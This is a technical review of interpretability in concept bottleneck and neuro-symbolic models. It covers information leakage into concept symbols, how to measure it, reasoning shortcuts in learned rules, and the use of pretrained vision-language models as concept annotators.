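Leakage differs from misassignment in that comparing symbols with annotations doesn't reveal it. The exclusive-or of two bits shows how far apart the two problems can be. Suppose the inference layer adds the two symbol values and answers 1 if the sum exceeds 1.25. No such layer can compute the exclusive-or from the bits themselves, but an extractor trained together with it can shape the values to make it work:

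| True bits | Reported values | Sum | Decision | Decision after setting both symbols to the true bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0, right | 0, right |
| 1 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.40 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 0 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.95 | 1.40 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1 and 1 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | 0, right | 1, wrong |

Every symbol is on the correct side of 0.5 and every decision is right. But when a person replaces the values with the true bits, three of the four decisions become wrong. The extractor has in effect computed the exclusive-or and encoded the answer in the values.

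Parisini and colleagues found a real case almost as stark. They trained two models on computer-generated pictures of colored objects, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both got essentially every symbol and every decision right, so an inspector could not have told them apart from those two accuracy scores alone. When the researchers replaced all symbol values with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy, while the second fell 67 points below the accuracy that the true concepts allow.

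### Measuring leakage with the "or" rule

The driving rule, stop for a red light or a pedestrian, has the same form as the task that Parisini and colleagues use to illustrate leakage. Their systems received seven numbers and had to predict two yes-or-no concepts and a decision that was "yes" if either concept was present. The researchers compared three models by plotting the values of the first symbol:

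- The first was trained independently, and its symbols were rounded to 0 or 1 before they reached the inference layer. Before rounding, most values were close to 0 or 1, apart from a group near 0.5 where the extractor was unsure.
- The second was trained jointly with λ = 1. Its symbols were just as accurate, but the values also varied with the other concept and with the decision.
- The third was trained jointly with λ = 0.01. The values of its first symbol resembled the distribution of the decision more than that of the concept.

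In terms of the car example, the third model's "red light" symbol had come to mean mostly "stop". When the researchers corrected the symbols one at a time, the first model's accuracy rose steadily, but the models with more leakage did worse.

To put a number on this, Parisini and colleagues use two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* H(y) is the uncertainty about the decision y, and the *mutual information* I(c, y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces it. If c is the true concept and ĉ is the symbol's value, the leakage from the decision into that symbol is

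max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)).

Suppose red lights and pedestrians each appear in half of all scenes, independently of each other. The car then stops in three quarters of scenes, and knowing whether there is a red light removes 38 percent of the uncertainty about the decision. A symbol called "red light" that revealed the decision completely would remove 100 percent, so its leakage score would be 0.62. A second score shows whether pairs of symbols reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

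Across eight data sets, the first score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when all their symbols were corrected. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score itself was well above zero even for models without leakage. The first score can still miss leakage because it compares totals. A symbol that lost some information about its concept and gained the same amount about something else would score 0.

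Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what the symbols add once all the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

To estimate leakage, they train two classifiers to predict the decision, one from the true concepts alone and the other from both the true concepts and the symbol values. The difference between the classifiers' errors is the estimated leakage. In the biopsy example, the grade leaves the treatment completely open and the exact value determines it, so the leakage is one bit. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

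The two measures can disagree sharply. If the true concepts fully determine the decision, as in the "or" task, H(y | c) is 0 and Makonnen and colleagues' measure must be 0 as well, even for a "red light" symbol that has come to mean "stop". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage more simply, as any accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow, and this must also be 0 here. Both this definition and Makonnen and colleagues' measure detect information that the whole list of concepts lacks, but not information that has moved from one symbol to another.

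### Causes of leakage

A low λ is only one cause of leakage. When Parisini and colleagues raised λ, leakage fell but leveled off above zero. At still higher values, training sometimes failed. On one task, with λ at 10 or more, only three runs in five got more than 90 percent of decisions right.

Missing concepts also caused leakage. When the researchers removed some of the annotated concepts from each of five data sets, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 comparisons. At low values of λ, decisions stayed about as accurate as before because the remaining symbols carried the information that the missing ones would have provided. A developer could easily conclude from this accuracy that the shorter list of concepts is good enough.

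An inference layer that is too simple has a similar effect, as in the exclusive-or example. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons when a linear layer had to learn a nonlinear rule. Developers choose linear layers so that people can follow the reasoning, but when the rule is more complicated than the layer, part of that reasoning moves into the extractor, where nobody can follow it.

Leakage also depends on the format of the symbols. It was higher when the inference layer received unbounded raw scores than when it received probabilities. *Concept embedding models* represent each symbol with a list of numbers, 16 in these experiments, instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which such a model kept essentially the same accuracy in identifying bird species after its developers removed up to 90 percent of the annotated concepts.

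### Would yes-or-no symbols solve the problem?

Rounding turns both 0.62 and 0.58 into 1, so the inference layer receives the same value for both. Researchers call rounded symbols *hard* and unrounded ones *soft*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the decision that soft symbols contain beyond what the hard ones contain. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used two artificial tasks in which the concepts were unrelated to the decision. Models with soft symbols were still highly accurate, but with hard symbols their accuracy dropped to about 0.5, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant.

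But rounding also discards doubts that a good decision should consider. In the same study, the researchers therefore ran the extractor many times with random parts switched off, rounded the symbols each time and averaged the resulting decisions. This recovered some accuracy on tasks with ambiguous concepts. When they averaged soft predictions without rounding, accuracy was higher on every data set, which they took as a sign that the leakage had returned.

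Researchers disagree about whether hard symbols can leak. Parisini and colleagues hold that they can't by definition, while Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one might expect. Differences in training explain much of the disagreement. One hard symbol carries at most one bit, but eight of them can form 256 combinations, more than enough to label 200 bird species. Mistakes can carry information too. Suppose "pedestrian" wrongly switches on for police officers directing traffic from a car. If the inference layer is trained on the extractor's rounded output, it can learn to use that mistake. Parisini and colleagues train the inference layer of their hard models only on the annotations, so it can't learn to use the extractor's mistakes.

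### Symbols that respond to the wrong part of the picture

A symbol may also be accurate because the model uses evidence from the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of bird photographs and measured how much the symbols' values changed. Covering the part that a symbol names, such as the tail for "tail color", changed its value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, the predicted tail color stayed the same when the tail was covered, and they conclude that the model infers it from the head and body.

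Margeloiu and colleagues had reported something similar with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a value. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg color" missed the legs. They warned that the maps may be unreliable here. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also used such maps and concluded that models can predict a bird part's attributes without seeing the part. The masking results make the finding more convincing because they don't depend on saliency maps.

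The annotations encourage this behavior. In the version of the bird data that these studies use, every photograph of a species has the same annotations. A picture in which leaves hide the tail is still marked with the species' typical tail color, so the extractor can match the annotation only by using other parts of the picture. Raman and colleagues also prove that such predictions can be accurate when concepts are correlated. Suppose ten other attributes each indicate the tail color with 95 percent reliability, and each appears in 30 percent of pictures, independently of the others. By their bound, a detector that ignores the tail can then predict its color with an error of at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8 percent.

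Raman and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage. A tail-color symbol that relies on the bird's head might pass only the tail color to the inference layer. But it would fail on an unusual bird, and a birdwatcher who reads "red tail" would wrongly assume that the system had found a red tail in the picture.

More varied training data helped. Once training included half of the available combinations, a symbol's value differed by only 0.06 between artificial pictures of triangles and squares with the same true concept, and by 0.14 between real photographs. Deliberate tampering had a larger effect. A seven-layer network identified every triangle and square correctly, but the researchers could move its symbols across their full range by altering only the irrelevant parts of the picture. Covering another shape moved them by only 0.05, so the full-range shifts reflect an attack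 more than everyday use.

### The case for removing leakage

In 2026, researchers began to argue openly about whether leakage is a fault. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) defend the stricter view, that it is, in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Ordinary training requires a symbol's value to contain everything about its concept but does not prevent it from containing more. In the extreme case, a value could encode the whole picture and still predict the concept perfectly.

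Their remedy adds a third term to the training objective. It sets a fixed target for each symbol's value before that value is converted to a probability. The target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the distance from the target. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The values behind the probabilities 0.62 and 0.58 are only 0.17 apart, so the noise obscures the code from the biopsy example.

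To test this, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the list of concepts and measured how much the symbols still revealed about them. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with one trained under the strongest penalty. All figures are percentages, and the first two columns show how much of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes the symbols removed.

| Data | Withheld information, ordinary | Withheld information, penalty | Right decisions, ordinary | Right decisions, penalty |
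| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Colored shapes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The symbols lost little accuracy. For birds, it fell from 96.3 to 95.8 percent. On the two artificial data sets, decision accuracy fell sharply, because the listed concepts are of little use for predicting the answer and the ordinary model had been relying on other information. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider this a loss, since the high accuracy had never come from the concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little, so the method doesn't work in every case.

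The measure can also miss leaked information. With a weak penalty, the model for colored shapes was still right every time, although by this measure its symbols revealed only 2.5 percent of the withheld information. The listed concepts alone allow about 30 percent accuracy, so something else must have leaked, perhaps the shape itself, which was the decision and not one of the attributes the researchers looked for.

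### The case for keeping some of it

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, starts from the same collapse in accuracy but concludes that systems should be allowed to use information beyond the listed concepts. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. A system limited to the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want it. The extra information must stay separate from the part of each symbol that a person changes in an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this *benign leakage* and requires that the extra part hold whatever the concepts lack for the decision (sufficiency) and that each concept's own contribution stay in its own symbol (localization).

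The main test used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had 22 symbols and 500 other values without names or annotations. During training, it also made each decision a second time with all symbols set to their annotated values, and training added a penalty for errors in this second decision. The comparison model was trained independently and had only the 22 symbols.

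| | With 500 unnamed values | 22 symbols only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the symbols (mean ROC-AUC) | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Right decisions | 73.31% | 47.61% |

*ROC-AUC* is the probability that a symbol has a higher value for a random picture with the concept than for a random picture without it, so guessing scores 50 percent. The two models score practically the same. The leaky model also did better when the researchers corrected its symbols. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two inference layers. On average, 4.31 of the five belonged to the same symbols. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the added penalty, the overlap was only 2.01.

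These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model is as interpretable as the other one. ROC-AUC concerns only the named symbols, and Parisini and colleagues had already shown with matched pairs that models with equal scores can differ greatly in leakage. The comparison of weights covers only the five largest, but hundreds of small weights can add up to a large effect. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model identified the right species and the other model did not, and a person can't tell why from the 22 symbols.

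The model also kept its extra information in a separate place, which affects what the test can show. Someone who inspects the model can at least see that it has 500 values without names. In the biopsy example, the extra information is inside the symbol "high grade", where nobody would look for it. The two camps are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues themselves suggest a separate variable for information that the concepts lack, and Kalampalikis and colleagues built a system with such a channel and trained it not to rely on that channel too much. Their system also lets each symbol influence only the decisions for which it is relevant, so "T-shirt" depends on "tops" and not on every symbol in the list.

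### What each side means by "interpretable"

Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can trace its output entirely to meaningful concepts. Almudévar and colleagues similarly require that a concept fully explain the value of its symbol. Under either definition, a leaky model is less interpretable than one without leakage, and no experiment is needed to show this. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that the field has no agreed, measurable definition. He therefore relies on the usual substitutes: accurate symbols, useful interventions and sensible weights. A leaky model can do as well as any other on these measures.

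Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a model without leakage doesn't give a full explanation either if its list is missing important concepts, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is a fair point about usefulness, but when a model without leakage gets a bird wrong, a person can follow the whole path from the symbols to the mistake. With the leaky model, they can follow only part of it and can't tell how much is missing. The experiments can't settle whether usefulness or being able to trace a mistake matters more, because that depends on whether someone wants the best available decision or needs to account for the one that was made.

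Correcting a symbol can also improve a decision even if the model doesn't use the concept as a person would. Concept embedding models respond well to corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts in favor of leakage. Such a model prepares two lists of numbers for each symbol, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Because training often includes random corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the decision into whichever list is correct. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five data sets. In those cases, a correction may improve the decision because the selected list contains part of the answer.

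### Correcting some symbols and not others

The penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga added to training counts errors only when every symbol is set to its true value. In practice, a person will often correct a few symbols and leave the rest. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, studies this case, and its results limit the earlier defense.

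Digit addition shows how a true correction can do harm even without leakage. Suppose the system reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and gets the correct sum, 8. If a person corrects the first digit to 3, the sum becomes 7, and it returns to 8 only after the person corrects the second digit to 5. Unnamed values can also cause harm, because the inference layer may have learned to use them to make up for a symbol's typical mistakes. When a person corrects the symbol, the unnamed values don't change, so they compensate for a mistake that is no longer there.

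Verghese and colleagues prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions don't prevent a symbol trained on human annotations from misleading people. They construct cases in which localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but correcting the symbol increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. The conditions describe where information is stored but don't limit what the inference layer does when a person changes part of it.

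In their main experiment, they drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts from the bird data, trained models with additional unnamed values on each list, and corrected the symbols in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average error rose above its starting level at any point.

| | Penalty on errors with all symbols corrected | Same, plus a penalty on each harmful step |
| --- | --- | --- |
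| Harmful orders | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest increase in error along the way (mean) | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Right decisions | 78.21% | 78.11% |

The first column uses the kind of penalty Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed. As intended, the average error was lower with all 50 symbols corrected than with none. But in nine out of ten correction orders, there was a point at which the corrections so far had raised the error. The second penalty compares the error before and after one more correction and counts only increases. It removed most of the harm with almost no loss of accuracy, though half of the orders still included such a point.

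The increases were small on average, but an average over many pictures can hide larger harm to a few of them. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left more of the decision unexplained, which is also when developers have the most reason to allow leakage. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that the random orders are another limitation. A radiologist would probably start with the symbols that look wrong, and the study doesn't show whether that order is safer.

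## What happens when the system learns its own rules?

In the driving and digit examples, people wrote the rule and the network only had to find symbols that fit it. For many tasks nobody can write the rule down, so some systems learn both the rule and the symbols from inputs and decisions alone.

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name that learns its own rule and stores it as a table with one cell for every pair of symbols. To add two handwritten digits, the system picks a symbol for each picture, looks up the cell for that pair and returns the number in it. Neither the symbols nor the cells mean anything at first. After each example, training adjusts only the choice that the system was least confident about, which may be the symbol for a picture or the number in a cell. The system got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with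 97.2 percent for DeepProbLog, which was given the rule for addition. *From Perception to Programs* (Tang and Ellis, 2023) describes a similar method that learns symbols together with a program and penalizes long programs.

If a system learns both its symbols and its rules, a wrong rule can make up for wrong symbols. Together they then give the correct decision on every training example, but they don't have their intended meaning. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

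### A parity test that subtracts

In the main example, a system has to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd (1) or even (0). The training data contain every pair in which both digits are even, both are odd, or an odd digit is followed by an even one. The system learns to assign the symbol 0 to even digits and 1 to odd digits, then subtract the second symbol from the first.

| Pair | Example | Symbols | First minus second | Right answer |
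| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even, even | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 7, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | 7, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 2, 7 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

An inspector who reads "first digit minus second digit" would conclude that the system computes a difference and that the order of the digits matters. Both conclusions are wrong about the task, which involves a sum, and a sum is the same in either order. An inspector who also trusts the names of the symbols would think that a picture of a 7 followed by a 2 shows a 1 followed by a 0. Correcting the symbols to 7 and 2 makes matters worse, because the rule then returns 5.

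With the correct rule, the same symbols would be an ordinary reasoning shortcut, and the system would get even the unseen pair right, because 0 + 1 is odd. The wrong rule causes the failure here, but it is hard to notice because the symbols are also wrong. If the symbols had been the true digits, anyone could have seen that subtraction gives 5 for a 7 and a 2.

The −1 is at least obviously wrong, and an inspector could produce it without any new pictures by setting the symbols to 0 and 1. A mistake in a rule stored as a table might not stand out. Training never uses the cell for 0 followed by 1, so that cell could contain "even", which looks like any other answer.

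### What counts as the intended meaning?

During training, the symbols of such a system have no names, so a different order or labeling is not in itself a mistake. Suppose a driving system learns a symbol A that is on when there is *no* pedestrian, a symbol B that is on when there is a red light, and the rule "stop if A is off or B is on". This rule means "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", which is correct.

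The definition of intended meaning allows such changes. Let β now be the rule that the system has learned and β\* the right one. The symbols and the rule have their intended meaning if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P puts the true concepts in a different order and ψ relabels the values of each one separately, without merging any. The learned rule has to undo both changes before it applies the right rule. Each symbol then tracks one true concept, and the system decides correctly even in scenes that were not in the training data.

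The verdict depends on which list of true concepts people have in mind. If the list contained only "odd" and "even" for each picture, the symbols in the parity example would be perfect and only the subtraction would be wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that several lists, at different levels of detail, may suit the same task.

### Why there are so many joint shortcuts

To count joint shortcuts, one counts every *pair* of a remapping and a rule that fits the training data, and then subtracts the pairs with the intended meaning. In the driving task with two symbols, suppose a rule says "stop" for k of the four symbol combinations. Each of the three "stop" scenes can then map to any of those k combinations, and the empty scene to any of the other 4 − k. There are 4, 6 and 4 such rules for k = 1, 2 and 3, so the number of pairs that fit is

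4 × 1³ × 3 + 6 × 2³ × 2 + 4 × 3³ × 1 = 216.

Eight of these are harmless, because the two symbols can come in either order and either on or off can mean "present" for each. That leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 when the rule is given.

Merging symbols increases the number of possible tables much further. A parity system that uses two of its ten symbols needs only 4 of the 100 cells in its table. The other 96 can each contain "odd" or "even" without changing any training decision, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ different tables.

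Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts in versions of the parity task with fewer digits, assuming that the network reads each digit separately. One small version has 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones. The largest version they counted has about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 5 × 10²⁰ joint ones. If rules that differ only in unused cells count as the same rule, the joint figures fall to about 127 for the small version and 4.2 million for the largest. Most of the excess therefore comes from cells that play no part in training. These cells can still mislead someone who reads the table without knowing which symbols the network uses.

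As in the theorem for given rules, a perfect fit guarantees the intended meaning if the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts and mixing symbol combinations offers no advantage. The proof that the linear layer of a concept bottleneck model meets the second condition covers only weights that strongly favor one decision for each combination.

### Experiments with learned rules

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several types of system on decisions alone, with five random starting points each. They gave DeepProbLog the correct rule, while the others had to learn theirs. In three of the four tasks, all systems processed each digit or object separately.

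Before scoring the symbols, the researchers matched them as closely as possible to the true concepts, so that a harmless renaming would not count as an error. To score a rule, they fed it the true concepts, renamed in the same way, and checked its decisions. The table lists F1 scores for decisions, symbols and rule, in that order. In the shapes task, a system sorts computer-generated scenes into three classes, one of which requires a large cube and a large cylinder.

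| Task | DeepProbLog (rule given) | Concept bottleneck model | Deep Symbolic Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of two digits | 98 / 99 / – | 98 / 99 / 100 | 96 / 98 / 100 |
| Odd or even sum | 99 / 43 / – | 90 / 9 / 54 | 94 / 7 / 52 |
| Shapes | 99 / 25 / – | 99 / 19 / 1 | not tested |
| Real driving scenes | 69 / 44 / – | 62 / 43 / 42 | not tested |

The systems learned addition almost perfectly because the task requires a separate symbol for each digit. If a network used one symbol for both 3 and 8, the rule would receive the same input for 3 + 3 and 8 + 3, but would have to return 6 for the first and 11 for the second. Once each digit has its own symbol, the sums determine every cell of the table.

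Parity imposes no such restriction. All three systems in that row made good decisions, but the rules that two of them learned did little better than guessing when given the true digits. Deep Symbolic Learning used only two of its ten symbols. One concept bottleneck model likewise reduced its rule to four cells, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the exclusive-or of "odd" and "even". The researchers attribute this to a *simplicity bias*, meaning that training tends to find simpler solutions than the intended one.

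The driving results are harder to interpret because neither system made good enough decisions for a strict test. The concept bottleneck model also merged few combinations of symbols there, and the researchers suspect this is because it fit so poorly.

On the parity task, the remedies that need no annotations (reconstruction, the entropy penalty and contrastive learning) did not improve the symbols or the rule, even in combination. Contrastive learning did reduce merging, but the measure of merging checks only whether each symbol appears at all. A network can use all ten symbols and still assign several different symbols to the same digit.

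### What annotations don't fix

Most concept bottleneck models have annotated symbols, so we can learn little about them from the results without annotations. In a more relevant experiment, the researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on the three kinds of pairs in the parity example and tested it on an even digit followed by an odd one. In some runs they annotated every digit, and in others they trained the rule directly by giving it true digits and the right answer. The table shows decision F1.

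| Training | Familiar kinds of pairs | Even digit, then odd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions only | 99 | 1 |
| Decisions and direct training of the rule | 99 | 1 |
| Decisions and annotations | 97 | 40 |
| All three | 97 | 97 |

A score of 1 is far worse than guessing. The model had learned something definite that gave the wrong answer for nearly every new pair, much as subtraction would.

Full annotation raised the score only to 40. A model can recognize a 2 and a 7 perfectly and still get a 2 followed by a 7 wrong, because no training decision covered that order. When given the true digits, the rule scored 88 on familiar pairs and 31 on new ones. Even with all three kinds of training, it scored only 69 on the new pairs, with a standard deviation of 27 points, so good decisions didn't guarantee a good rule.

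A system also can't learn from annotations which of two concepts matters if they nearly always occur together. Suppose a driving system has accurate symbols for red lights and for waiting cars, and every training picture with one also has the other. It could learn to stop for the waiting cars and then drive through a red light on an empty road. An inspector who tested only the symbols would find nothing wrong. An inspector who read the rule could find the fault, but only by noticing that the rule left out red lights.

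### Putting the names right after training

Since the symbols start without names, a natural idea is to train the system first and name them afterwards. Daniele and colleagues did this for digit addition by showing the trained network annotated digits and counting how often each digit received each symbol. Nearly all pictures of a given digit received the same symbol, but which symbol each digit got was random. They then chose the one-to-one naming that agreed with most of the annotations and reordered the rule table to match, which turned it into a readable addition table.

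For sums, one can even recover the names without annotated pictures. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' tables, symbol 0 combined with itself gives 8, so symbol 0 must stand for the digit 4. Symbol 7 combined with itself gives 0, so symbol 7 stands for the digit 0. This works because the decisions are numbers with known meanings. One can't tell which symbol is a 3 and which is a 7 from a table that contains only "odd" and "even".

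The symbols may be useful before anyone names them. Daniele and colleagues kept the network that had learned addition, gave it an empty rule table and trained it on subtraction using one example for each pair of digits. It got 98.1 percent of the answers right.

Marconato and colleagues point out that renaming works only if the system has shuffled the true concepts and not merged them. In the parity task, two symbols can match at most two of the ten digits, and Deep Symbolic Learning identified only 20 percent of digits correctly after the best possible matching. A person could still accurately give its symbols the broader names "even" and "odd", but a merged symbol doesn't always have a useful broader name. A symbol that covers pedestrians and red lights could be called "reason to stop", but that name adds no information to the decision "stop".

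The number of annotated examples a person needs depends on how cleanly the system has separated the concepts. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) study this for values on a continuous scale, such as an object's position. Their method predicts each true concept from all the learned variables, with a penalty that favors using only one of them, and then assigns each concept its own variable. They prove that the assignment is correct with high probability if there are enough examples. The required number of examples grows slowly with the number of concepts. In the simplest version, with a 5 percent chance of error, going from 10 concepts to 100 raises the required number by about 40 percent.

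The guarantee assumes that each learned variable is already a transformed copy of one true concept, and that the variables are not strongly correlated. In a test with ten concepts, 20 annotated examples were enough to match one learning method's variables to the concepts almost perfectly. For another method, 20 examples left 41 percent of the concepts matched to the wrong variable, and 1,000 examples still left 2 percent. With 10,000 examples the matching was essentially perfect for both, but the second method's variables accounted for only 28 percent of the variation in the concepts they matched, compared with 77 percent for the first. A procedure that has to name every variable will therefore also name variables that represent their concepts poorly, even when it finds the best available match.

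*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) presents a system that learns rules about unlabeled images using placeholder symbols. A multimodal language model, which handles both pictures and text, then names the placeholders so people don't have to, but this doesn't solve the problem of merged symbols.

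## What changes when a pretrained model supplies the symbols?

A developer can use a pretrained model instead of training a concept extractor from scratch. Companies have trained large models on huge collections of text and pictures, and many of these models can take a photograph and the word "pedestrian" and output whether the photograph shows a pedestrian. Researchers call these general-purpose models *foundation models*, and the ones that handle both pictures and text *vision-language models*. A symbol supplied by one of them gets its meaning from the model's earlier training on other data, and that meaning may not match what the developer has in mind.

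### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, the pretrained model replaces the people who annotate pictures for a concept bottleneck model. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe the usual steps:

1. The developer, or a language model, writes a list of concepts, such as "red beak".
2. A vision-language model gives every training picture a value for each concept. Some models answer yes or no. Others, such as the widely used CLIP, turn the picture and the phrase into two lists of numbers and output how similar the lists are.
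3. The developer trains a smaller extractor to reproduce these values.
4. The developer trains a linear layer to get from the symbols to the decision.

A computer can check the arithmetic of the linear layer and measure how closely the extractor reproduces the values from step 2. Whether those values track red beaks depends on how the vision-language model uses the phrase "red beak". Checking that requires human annotations, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

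The second arrangement needs no further training. The developer writes a program and prompts a pretrained model to answer questions about the input, and the program computes the decision from the answers. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) call this *neuro-symbolic prompting* in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) give an example in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, where the input is a picture of two handwritten numbers. The model outputs "640, 280", the system converts both numbers to binary, and a logical circuit built from the rules of addition returns 920. The steps after "640, 280" can be checked mechanically, but the model's reading of the picture can't.

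In the third arrangement, a language model translates a problem from English into logical formulas, and a solver derives the answer from them. SatLM, a 2023 system, works this way. A computer can verify every step of the solver's deduction, but whether the formulas mean the same as the English text depends on the language model.

### Why pretraining might settle the meanings

Training on captions can teach a model to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, which training on only the labels "stop" and "go" doesn't do. If one photograph is captioned "a man crossing the road" and another "cars waiting at a red light", swapping the captions would make both wrong. Broad pretraining may therefore act like concept annotation, noisier than paid annotation but on a scale no developer could afford. It may also act like training on many tasks, because the same word has to fit captions, questions and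 instructions, and a swapped meaning would fail in most of them.

Another advantage of a prompted model is that its symbols aren't trained on the decisions. If the rule is faulty, the decision comes out wrong, and no training step adjusts the symbols to make the decision right. Stein and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing prompted models with Scallop and ISED, which learn their symbols from decisions. The table shows how far the better of these two systems leads the best prompted model. For the cases that the trained system got right and the prompted model got wrong, the last column gives the share in which the trained system's symbols were also right.

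| Task | Lead of the trained system (points) | Trained system's symbols also right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 11 | not measured |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 25 | not measured |
| Family relations in a short text | −39 | 0% |
| Plant species from a leaf | 31 | 16% |
| Questions about a scene of objects | −15 | 14% |

In the cases the researchers could check, the trained system's extra right answers rarely came from better symbols. They call the wrong symbols *symbol hallucinations*. In one text about a family, the prompted model extracted the correct relations, but the program's rules were too limited to derive an answer from them. Scallop got the right answer by wrongly reporting that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Symbol hallucinations include reasoning shortcuts and cases like this one, in which the rules are incomplete and only a wrong symbol leads to the recorded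 answer.

The comparison covers only cases in which the prompted system failed, so it doesn't show that the prompted models' symbols are generally right. The leaf result is also uncertain. When people judged the symbols from the pictures, most rejected Scallop's description of the leaf's edge and shape. But the judges often disagreed with each other, and on texture they agreed barely more than by chance. Some properties in the plant database may not be visible in a photograph.

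Prompted models were less affected by small changes in the pictures. On handwritten arithmetic, slight visual noise lowered the trained system's score by 21 points and the prompted system's by 6. The trained systems' lead also shrank as the pretrained models got larger. The strongest pretrained models tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### How well do the names fit the pictures?

Debole and colleagues tested the first arrangement by comparing annotations from three pretrained models with existing human annotations. The models were CLIP; Grounding DINO, which looks for objects that match a phrase; and LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about pictures. The table gives precision and then recall, in percent.

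| Annotator | Computer-generated objects | Celebrity faces | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

It is surprising that the models did better on the bird data than on the generated pictures. The bird data involve details such as beak shape and feather pattern, while the generated pictures show plain objects in plain colors, and all three models must have seen many red things in training. Debole and colleagues suspect that the generated pictures differ too much from the photographs the models learned from. If so, a word can be reliable in one kind of picture and nearly useless in another, and a developer who has tested "red" on photographs has to test it again on other kinds of picture.

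These annotators are small by current standards. Developers have tended to choose small ones because running a large model on every training picture for every concept is expensive.

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models on simpler pictures. A Bongard problem has twelve black-and-white diagrams, six on each side, and the diagrams on each side share a property that those on the other side lack. In the most relevant test, the researchers told the models both properties and asked which one applied to each diagram. A concept extractor does the same job when its symbols are already named.

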